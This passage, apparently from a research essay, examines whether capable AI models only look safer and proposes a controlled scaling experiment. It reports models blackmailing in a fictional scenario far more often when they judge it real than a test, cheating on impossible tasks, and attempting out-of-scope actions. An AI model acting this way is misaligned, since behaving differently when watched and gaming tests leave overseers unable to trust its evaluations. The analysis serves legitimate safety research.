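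Many tests also count only successful misbehaviour. Suppose Sol and Astra had been equally willing to misbehave, each attempting something out of scope in 30% of AISI's runs. If Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, the completed actions would come to about 6% and 29% of runs, much as AISI found. The gap would then reflect only a difference in skill. The cheating rates on impossible tasks have the same weakness, since a model that tries to cheat and fails is not counted as cheating. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, got the best score on a test of harmful tasks that treats failed attempts at harm as safe.

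For the people affected, though, it makes little difference whether an agent became more willing or just more able. Stronger models also get longer tasks and wider access, so failures can become more frequent even if each step becomes safer. If failures are independent, an agent that goes wrong on 1% of its steps has a 63% chance of at least one failure in a 100-step task. A better agent that goes wrong on only 0.2% of its steps but takes on 1,000-step tasks has a chance of about 86%. The better agent fails on fewer of its steps but in more of its tasks, and both are reasonable measures of how often it fails.

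Other confounds make capable models look safer than they are. Some models notice when they are being tested. "Agentic Misalignment" (Lynch et al., 2025) put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail someone. It did so in 55% of the cases where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. If a later model had the same tendencies but recognised tests 60% of the time instead of 10%, its measured blackmail rate would fall from about 50% to 26%. Developers also hold back models that do badly. Figures for released models will leave out GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, and so may make the technology look better than it is.

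### An experiment that would isolate capability

*Refusing the Impossible* comes close to a fair comparison with two gpt-oss models from OpenAI, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger model did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities, hallucinating on 26% against the smaller model's 30%, but no better on plausible inventions, at 80% against 79%. One pair can't establish a trend, but testing more models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size could provide much stronger evidence.

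Researchers would train models of perhaps five sizes on the same data. They would make two versions of each, one with a fixed course of safety training and one without, and train several copies of every version, because repeating the same training can produce different results. All the models would get the same tools, permissions and flawed objective. Earlier experiments with known objectives also held the reward fixed, but usually with small agents or few sizes of language model.

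The tasks could resemble those of Zhong and colleagues, with tests that contradict the instructions. The models should be able to complete versions without the contradiction about equally often, so that the larger models don't benefit from finding the work easier. The researchers would record attempts to cheat separately from successes, and count the times a model pointed out the contradiction or asked what to do. They would mix the tasks in with ordinary work to make the test hard to recognise. They would need about 1,250 tasks per model to detect a fall in the cheating rate from 30% to 25% between two models with reasonable confidence.

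The versions without safety training would be the most informative. If the larger ones cheated less and questioned the instructions more, greater capability would be producing some wisdom by itself, as the tendency claim predicts. If only the versions with safety training improved with size, greater capability would be making models better at learning what their developers chose to teach.
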